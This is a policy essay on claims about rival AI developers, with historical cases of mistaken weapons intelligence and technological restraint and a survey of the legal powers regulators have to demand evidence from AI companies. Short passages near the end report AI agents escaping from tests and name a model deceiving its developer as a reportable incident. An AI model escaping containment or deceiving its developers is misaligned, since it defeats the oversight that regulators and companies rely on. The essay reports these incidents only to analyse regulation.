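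The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961. Belfield and Ruhl use Ellsberg's count, which gives the Americans a lead of ten to one. The estimate that US intelligence agencies agreed on that September, since declassified, gives a smaller lead of between 1.6 and 4 to one. The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead, was imaginary on either figure.

The forecasters had mostly estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, then assumed that the Soviet government would want that many. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was producing missiles "like sausages". The Air Force, which stood to operate the new American missiles, tended to give the highest figures, and the Army and Navy dissented but had little influence. The dispute was settled by Corona, the first American spy satellite, which returned its first film in August 1960. Within about a year,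 analysts had seen enough of the likely launch sites to rule out a Soviet force of hundreds of missiles.

By then the United States had begun a large missile programme, which it continued after the correction. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and presidents now have only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. Belfield guesses that the scare brought the build-up of ICBMs forward by about five years.

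Belfield also thinks that correcting the error in public did some harm. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, revealed in a speech that the United States knew how weak the Soviet missile force was. Belfield argues that this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev had announced the Soviet test of the largest bomb in history four days before Gilpatric spoke, although Belfield presents the test, which took place nine days after the speech, as an immediate response. The rest of his argument is more plausible, and it suggests that officials who learn that a rival is weak should think carefully about how they make that public.

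### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. Soviet officials wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat and, at least partly for that reason, according to Belfield, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme.

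Much of the Soviet biological weapons work took place at Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. A plant for growing dangerous bacteria looks much like one for growing useful bacteria, so satellite photographs helped less than they had with missiles. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute continued through the 1980s.

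Defectors revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, reached Britain in 1989 and said it was far larger than Western intelligence had believed. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992 and said tens of thousands of people had taken part. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. By then, Western governments had relied for almost two decades on a treaty that the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, had been breaking.

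### How long the errors lasted

| Case | Error | Main correction | Approximate time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Too high | Documents captured in Strasbourg | 2½ years after Germany's decision |
| Bomber gap | Too high | Photographs from spy planes | 2 to 3 years |
| Missile gap | Too high | Photographs from satellites | 4 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Too low | Defectors | 17 years after the treaty |

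Every correction depended on evidence that the rival had not chosen to reveal. Correction came fastest for bombers and slowest for laboratories with an innocent public purpose, which suggests that mistakes about AI could last a long time. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Satellites can find large data centres, but their photographs don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

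The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited by Belfield and Ruhl, warns that governments can easily fake advances in AI and that their rivals might then spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work. China's open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and test them, a check that wasn't available for Soviet missiles.

### Why famous cases don't give an error rate

Belfield and Ruhl call the Chinese Communist Party a real threat and say that nuclear scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb given what they knew in 1942. They do not conclude that claims about rivals are usually false, but they advise gathering good intelligence about a rival's capabilities and intentions, and assessing it soberly, before starting a crash programme.

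Belfield's essay also warns about secrecy. Ellsberg reported that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him from telling his colleagues why he was leaving, and the 1961 missile estimate was so highly classified that few people could learn the missile gap was a myth. Belfield also urges experts not to give up their power too easily. He thinks neither crash programme would have happened as it did if scientists had not argued for it and done the work.

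The 2022 paper's reassurance about AI has held up less well than its historical account. It gave American dominance in chips, research and talent as a reason not to panic, but Chinese developers have since narrowed the gap with the American frontier to about half a year.

One reader objected that the scientists of 1942 look foolish only in hindsight. If there was a fair chance that Hitler would get the bomb first, building one was sensible, even though the fear turned out to be wrong. Belfield agrees about 1942, but he is more troubled that the build-up continued after accurate information arrived, in 1944 and again in 1961. That is a better criticism, because the people in charge were much less uncertain by then.

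Historians write about the four weapons cases largely because somebody made a mistake, so the serious mistakes in all four don't show that such claims are nearly always wrong. Suppose officials made 100 claims about rivals and 20 were wrong. If half of the wrong claims but only one in 20 of the right ones became famous, there would be 10 famous wrong claims and four famous right ones. The error rate among the famous claims would be 71 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among all 100.

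Nobody has a full list of past arms-race and inevitability claims, and many are still secret. The claims are also hard to score for accuracy. Compton's warning of June 1942 was reasonable but false. The same warning two years later would have been much harder to defend, and it isn't obvious whether to count these as one error or two. Some of the same agencies claimed both a bomber gap and a missile gap within a few years, so the two claims are hardly independent evidence.

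States have often underestimated their rivals too. Belfield mentions an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took four years. After the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were mostly too low for much of the 1960s. When a reader complained about his choice of cases, Belfield replied that he had meant them as cautionary tales and would like someone to study which error is more common. He suspects overestimates are more common, because armed forces and their suppliers get money by emphasising threats.

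### Eventually, or just as soon?

People who call a technology inevitable often mean only that someone will build it eventually. To justify building it now, they need the much stronger claim that it will arrive just as soon and be just as dangerous whatever they do.

Somebody would probably have built an atomic bomb eventually, because physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939. But Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought it forward by perhaps a decade, since a government could hardly have justified such spending in peacetime. The Soviet Union caught up by 1949 with the help of stolen American secrets. If the first bomb had come in the mid-1950s, Stalin would have been dead, and the United States and the Soviet Union might have found it easier to agree on international controls. Belfield admits this is speculative, but a delay can clearly matter even if the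 technology still arrives. Similarly, a company that brings a dangerous capability forward by three months is responsible for those three months, even if a competitor would have developed it anyway.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputed the inevitability claim in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). AI Impacts has since collected case studies of technologies that people resisted. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken*, also from 2022, that restraint is more common than people think, partly because unbuilt technologies are easy to overlook. Such lists have their own selection problem, though, because some abandoned technologies were simply bad products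 and took little restraint to give up.

### Edited children

Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. Gene editing became much easier after 2012, and in December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and had broad public support. The same month, Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering applications to try it.

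In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 96 countries with relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly permitted it.

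Anyone who predicted in 2015 that someone would make a baby from an edited embryo was right within three years, but a prediction that the practice would spread regardless of what scientists and governments did would have been wrong, at least for the following years, when nobody was known to have repeated the experiment. Demand was small because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened. The procedure also needed a fertility clinic, which could lose its licence, and it produced a child whose genes others could test. China also held back, though no treaty required it to. In 2025, however, American start-ups raised money to develop embryo editing, so the restraint may not last if they find paying customers.

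### Supersonic airliners

President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, the Soviet Union was working on the Tu-144, and the American airline Pan Am had just taken options to buy Concordes. Supporters of the American project warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation if it did not build its own.

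Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, after protests about sonic booms and doubts about the cost. Concorde entered service in 1976, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for a few months from 1977. The American program's supporters were right that other countries would build such aircraft, and the United States lost that race. But only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national carriers, while Boeing sold its slower 747 to airlines around the world.

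Restraint held mainly because supersonic airliners burned too much fuel to make money. It also helped that nobody could secretly fly one over a city. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over its land, which closed valuable routes to both American and foreign aircraft and made the foreign ones less attractive. A large market can therefore influence a technology that other countries build. In June 2025 Donald Trump ordered an end to the ban, a few months after an American company had flown a supersonic test aircraft. Supersonic airliners may well return, but the halt has lasted decades.

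Coming second also did little harm because the rivals were competing over commercial air travel. Losing a race for a decisive weapon would be more serious, so the case is a better guide to commercial claims about AI than to military ones.

### Is AI harder to restrain?

Supporters of rapid development can reply that AI has none of the weaknesses that held these technologies back. Few people wanted edited embryos and airlines lost interest in Concorde, but businesses already pay large sums for AI. AI is also useful for almost everything, so a government that restricts it to prevent one danger gives up many unrelated benefits. Copies of a model can also run on ordinary servers, where outsiders can't see what they are doing.

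This is a strong argument against banning AI permanently. It is a weaker argument against delaying the most capable models, which still depend on advanced chips from very few suppliers. That dependence may fade as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer chips. Many Western countries almost stopped building nuclear reactors for decades, which shows that even a valuable technology can be slowed. But China kept building them, so the example also supports the worry that restraint at home won't stop a rival.

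*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that a temporary delay could still be worthwhile if it lets safety researchers finish their work on one stage before the next begins. A few months might be enough for some stages, but others might need much longer.

### Claims that help to make themselves true

If China's leaders believe American statements that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world, they have a reason to start racing. Werner made this argument in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), describing a loop in which each side's fears lead it to act in ways that confirm the other's fears. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true through the actions it inspires. Scholars of international relations call this mechanism the security dilemma, in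 which one state's defensive measures look like a threat to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe.

Soviet officials built a biological weapons programme in the mistaken belief that the United States still had one. Warnings about a weapon can also make it more attractive. Historians report that Shiro Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme before and during the Second World War, took an international ban on such weapons as a sign that they must be effective.

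The evidence for a similar effect on China is mixed. Werner lists Chinese responses to American chip controls, including limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. But she also notes that this was the third such fund in a decade, and the first two came before the controls of October 2022, so China was already trying to build its own chip industry. American companies have warned of a race since about 2017, and the available evidence still suggests that China has no crash programme to reach AGI first, though the warnings may have made one more likely.

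Some students of the Cold War doubt the action-reaction model of arms races, in which each side arms in response to the other. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) relies on studies by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who found in the 1970s that the United States had not instigated the arms race with the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, also cites Colin Gray's view that each country arms for many reasons of its own. War on the Rocks cites three Cold War studies prompted by concern that the action-reaction model had misguided American policy. If these writers are right, American restraint might change China's plans less than Werner hopes, and American talk of a race might also do less damage than she fears.

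The effect is easier to see among companies. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would build AGI first. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted a more careful developer at the frontier. Each new company added a strong competitor, which gave the others another reason not to slow down, although AI might have progressed almost as quickly without either company.

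### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement that challenged the idea that nobody can change the pace of AI development. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They worried that once AI systems did much of the research on their own successors, people might no longer understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

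The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The letter began with 1,224 signatures and had more than 1,300 a week later, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) gives a rough count based on early signatures and staff numbers from LinkedIn. It found that 546 people had signed at Anthropic (about one in ten), 350 at OpenAI (about one in 30) and 199 at Google DeepMind (about one in 50).

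Most employees did not sign the letter. They may have disagreed with it, been cautious about their employer or not seen it. The list of signatories is better evidence of what senior researchers think than of what employees think as a whole, since many of the best-known senior researchers are on it. xAI was absent from the list.

The companies gave up little by signing, because the statement commits nobody to slow down, sets no date or threshold, and asks the government to do the work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one. The signatories also disagree about what they might need. In comments that thezvi collected, Micah Carroll of OpenAI said the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague opposed stopping and promised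 to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, complained that the wording played down the danger, but a blunter letter would probably have had fewer signatures.

Companies have generally cited competition from rivals to ask for fewer rules or more help, but the employees' letter cited the same pressure to ask for a way to restrain everyone, including their own employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized their position as the claim that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. That claim is too strong for short pauses, since OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its training three weeks later, but nobody has tested it with a long pause.

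The signatories have yet to show that the tools they want can be built. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country or worldwide may build AI above a specified level of capability. Pacing would require someone to measure a model's capability before it was finished and to detect any model trained in secret. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. Another signatory from OpenAI, Geoff Penington, expects trouble with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back a product. Experts told Nolan that companies therefore want the government to set common rules and verify that any slowdown is happening.

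## What can regulators make a developer show?

Governments can verify a slowdown, or test the claim that a rival makes one impossible, only if they can get evidence that developers would rather keep private. In December 2026 the European Commission had the strongest legal power to demand that evidence. American authorities can mostly require a developer to tell the truth about its own model. Their authority covers its claims about a rival only if it makes them to customers or investors, or uses them to explain its own risks.

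| Power | Who may ask | What they may see | Largest penalty | Does it reach a claim about a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission and its AI Office | Documents, answers to questions, the model, its source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the developer uses it to justify a risk or repeats it in an official answer |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general; an emergency agency receives reports | Published policies, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Only as part of a statement about the developer's own risks |
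| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general and a new state office | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Much the same as in California |
| Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission | Documents, marketing materials, executives' testimony | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | Yes, if it could mislead customers |
| Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission | Documents and testimony about statements to investors | Fines and repayment of gains; investors can also sue | Yes, if it matters to investors |
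| White House accord | Nobody, by law | Whatever the company agrees to show | None | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, by agreement | Whatever the company agrees to show | None | Only through the company's own files |

Developers have made most of their claims about rivals to legislators, officials and the public, where these powers are weakest. Lying to a US agency or a congressional investigation is a federal crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker knew a statement of fact was false. A forecast that a bill will give China the lead would almost never meet that test. This gap is justified, because people should be able to argue with their government without risking prosecution for a wrong prediction. But it also lets a developer tell a Senate committee things about China that it couldn't safely put in a share prospectus.

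### The EU's power to ask and to test

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. The strictest rules, in Article 55, cover the most capable models, which could do harm across the EU. Their developers must assess and reduce that danger, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

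Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they write.

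The Commission can use this power only to get information that bears on a developer's compliance, so it can't open a general inquiry into whether China is catching up. But if a developer argues that its model's risks are acceptable because a rival's model is just as dangerous, the Commission can ask for the evidence about the rival, because it is now part of the case for compliance. The developer can then be fined for a careless claim that would have gone unpunished in a speech.

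Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide dangers. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. These experts could measure what a model does with and without a safeguard, but they would need schedules and accounts to work out how many weeks the safeguard had taken.

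Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to the model.

If the rival offers its model in the EU, the Commission can also ask the rival about its safeguards and compare the two sets of answers, which no American state can do.

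### When the Code allows comparison with another model

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused.

A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed. It may remove passages only where national security laws require it. This exception could matter for claims about China, because a company relying on classified American intelligence might be legally unable to show it to the AI Office.

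Signatories to the Code may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Unlike OpenAI's policy, the Code has no exception for a competitor's bad conduct. It lets developers take other companies' models into account, but under conditions that make it hard to justify going ahead by pointing to a careless rival.

A developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluations, if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model" or safer. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment that the AI Office has received. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, which will usually rule out a dangerous model without safeguards, even if anyone can download it. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards.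 It can assume it knows enough about its own models, or about a rival's model if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the trained parameters, so a rival's closed model will usually not qualify.

The Code thus allows a comparison with something safe, whereas the competitor clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a comparison with something unsafe.

The exemption for security is closer to the developers' reasoning. A signatory need not protect a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. This is sensible, because a thief who can download a better model gains little by stealing a worse one, and outsiders can check the condition by testing the open-weight model. But the Code does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a model that is worse at most tasks might still be better at designing pathogens. Open-weight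 models have also recently trailed the frontier by about half a year, so a developer could not use the exemption for its newest model.

### What the Commission has asked so far

As recently as May 2026, European regulators depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos by then.

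The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

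KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission officially confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

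The Commission's case may depend on how far the EU AI Act applies to research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about this. The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 also covers risks that arise during development. If the companies won on this point, the Commission would have trouble getting evidence about unreleased models, which often matter most when a developer says that a rival is close behind.

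No public account of these requests mentions a claim about a rival. Virkkunen has described competition as a source of danger. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports her view that some companies are under pressure and might release products they have not tested enough. A company that told her office it had weakened a safeguard to keep up with rivals would confirm her concern.

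### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The bill, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

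The companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that they must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These assessments give California some information about unreleased models, but they concern how dangerous a model is and need not show how far the company is ahead of its competitors.

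California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk from their own models, their management of that risk, and whether they follow their published frameworks. The ban doesn't cover a claim such as "China will overtake us within six months." The attorney general could challenge the claim "We can safely remove this filter, because a rival offers the same help," because it is partly about the developer's own risk.

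The developer would have a strong defence. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption protects honest mistakes, which is fair when the facts about a rival are uncertain, but "reasonable" should still require a company to have done some checking.

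California's law is more careful than most company policies about what a model's risks can be compared with. It excludes dangers from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model's output, such as a textbook. The fact that a rival's model gives the same information is therefore not enough for the exclusion to apply.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has tested it.

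Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal files could check whether a company followed its own procedure before citing a rival's conduct, which the public cannot check from the published policy alone. But if the auditor judges a company only against its own policy, a vague competitor clause will be easy to satisfy. Under OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's lack of safeguards, an auditor could at least look for evidence of that confirmation.

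California's 2026 laws AB 1405 and SB 813 address the auditors themselves. As first introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Rules for auditors matter because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to another after a bad report.

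### What developers tell customers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, and a company must have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it. The policy also covers claims about competitors' products, so a developer that advertised its model as safer than DeepSeek's would need tests to support the comparison. If the developer made the same claim in a letter to a senator, it would be lobbying, which the Constitution protects.

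At the end of September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had announced no violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands covering safety incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). A source told Axios that the agency also planned to question top executives and send demands to other AI companies. The investigation isn't known to concern claims about rivals, but marketing materials are a likely place to find them.

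The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and impose fines if the company breaks that order. State consumer laws are often harsher. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in October.

The FTC can also require companies to file special reports without suspecting them of wrongdoing. It used this power in 2024 to open an inquiry into cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. It could also ask every large American developer how long its safety tests take, which releases it delayed and what it knows about other companies' safeguards. The answers would be much better evidence of how much safeguards slow developers down than the figures developers now volunteer, but the FTC has not announced such a study.

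Federal law also lets a company sue a competitor for false advertising about the company's products, and the court can make both sides hand over documents. The risk of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to complain about "less careful companies" without naming any, which also makes the complaint impossible to check.

### What developers tell investors

Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list on the stock market, which will increase their legal risk from false statements about competitors. Federal law already forbids companies, listed or not, to mislead investors about important facts when selling shares. To list, a company files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff often ask for evidence behind claims such as being the market leader. If the prospectus contains an important falsehood, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to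 deceive them.

American law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but the statutory protection doesn't extend to initial public offerings. Calling a claim an opinion is not a complete defence either. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A company that wrote "we believe our closest rival is a year behind" while its own tests showed a gap of two months would risk liability.

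These rules let the SEC and the public compare what a company tells investors with what it says under its safety policy. For example, a company might tell investors that it was far ahead in the same month that it relied on having no significant lead under a safety policy like Anthropic's. But the company might have an innocent explanation, such as leading in sales but not in research. Prospectuses also contain long warnings about competition, so a careful lawyer can usually fit both messages into one document. And the SEC protects investors, so it has little reason to pursue a false claim that endangers the public without affecting the value of the company's shares.

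### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, called the commitments voluntary, and Trump, when asked whether the accord was binding, said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The accord gives no agency the right to demand evidence. But a company that falsely told customers it was following the accord could face a deception case, since the FTC has long held companies to voluntary promises, such as those in privacy policies.

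The same applies to the embedded evaluators. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see unreleased models, test schedules and the discussions that precede a decision, all of which a regulator might take months to obtain.

If one organisation worked inside both companies, it could become the first outsider able to compare two leading developers' safeguards in detail. It could then tell each company whether its beliefs about the other were correct, but both would have to let it share some of its conclusions, and competitors may refuse. Breaking either pledge carries no legal penalty, and a company that sets the terms of access can also narrow them. An evaluator who depends on that access may hesitate to publish something embarrassing.

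### What employees may reveal

Employees may be the only people who know whether a company believed its own claim about a rival. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

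An exaggerated claim about China would not usually qualify. But suppose a company announces that it has confirmed, as its framework requires, that a competitor lacks safeguards, and an employee knows that nobody tested the competitor's model. The company has probably made a false statement about following its framework, and the employee could report that under the law without showing that a catastrophe was likely. A precise competitor clause therefore protects whistleblowers better than a loose one.

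EU whistleblower rules cover violations of the AI Act. Signatories of the Code also promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about a model's dangers that they reasonably believe to be true. The SEC offers the strongest incentive, paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Its programme covers lies to investors, which could include lies about a competitor.

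### A safeguard lowered in March 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 an American developer, Company A, switches off a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. It announces that keeping the filter would protect nobody because Company B has released a comparable model without one. Both companies sell their models in the EU. A regulator would want answers to six questions.

| Question | Useful evidence | Power that could obtain it |
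|---|---|---|
| Is B's model as capable in biology? | The same tests on both models | None needed if B's model is open-weight; otherwise Article 92, if its conditions are met |
| Does B's model lack a comparable safeguard? | Attempts to get forbidden help; B's records | Article 91 request to B, or possibly an FTC order |
| Could dangerous users easily switch to B? | Prices, access rules, usage records | Article 91 requests to both, for part of the answer |
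| How much more harm could A's model now do? | Tests with and without the filter | A's report under the Code, then Article 92 |
| What did the filter cost A? | Accounts, schedules, lost sales | An FTC or SEC demand, if A told customers or investors about the cost; Article 91, if A uses it to justify the risk |
| Who decided, on what evidence, and when would A restore the filter? | Minutes, drafts, internal messages | Article 91, with help from whistleblowers or embedded evaluators |

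If A has signed the Code, it must finish a new risk assessment and update its report before the change reaches customers. The AI Office normally receives the report within five business days of its approval, but can allow up to 15 more if A acts in good faith and sends an interim version. A must show that "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable.

A and the Commission would probably disagree about what that phrase means. A could say that an attack stems from its model only if the attacker couldn't have used B's instead. The marginal-risk argument would then still apply, and A would need good evidence for the first three answers. The Commission could reply that harm caused with A's model stems from that model, whatever else the attacker could have used, so B's conduct hardly helps A. The Code doesn't settle the point, though its requirement that the reference model be *safe*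 favours the Commission's reading.

California would learn less. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But if A's framework already contains a competitor clause, A could argue that using the clause doesn't change the framework and so requires no new justification. If that argument held, companies with broader clauses would have to explain less. The attorney general could still ask a court to find A's announcement misleading if A had never tested B's model.

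The likely penalties also differ greatly. Suppose A has annual revenue of $20 billion and the filter was costing it 1 per cent of that, or $200 million a year.

| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Equal to the savings from removing the filter for |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | About 2 days |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | About 2 days |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 5 to 6 days |
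| EU | $600 million | 3 years |

A court could find several violations, and bad publicity may cost more than a fine. Still, only the EU's penalty is large enough to change the decision of a company that considers only money.

The answers also depend on who B is, and a regulator will rarely have both B's records and thorough outside tests of its model. If B is a Chinese company with an open-weight model, anyone can test the model, but B's records are probably out of reach. If B is an American company with a closed model, regulators can demand its records, but outsiders struggle to learn what the model can do without the safeguards on its public version.

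The third question is the hardest in either case, because no document at A or B shows what a would-be terrorist would do if A kept its filter on. A regulator can find out whether B's model is cheap and easy to run, and whether it would help with an attack, but must infer from that what the terrorist would do.

### Too few people, too many secrets

The power to demand a model is of little use to a regulator without people who can test it. The Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also handled research funding, policy and support for industry. Article 92 allows the Commission to hire outside experts, but many of them already work for the companies or depend on them for access to models. In California, companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which has traditionally dealt with earthquakes, floods and fires. Mayer Brown (2025)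 lists a model deceiving its developer among the incidents to be reported, and assessing such a report takes different skills from responding to natural disasters.

More staff would not solve every problem. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, so even an honest answer to the Commission may be wrong. A large fine for a misleading answer about China could also lead to a trade dispute, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

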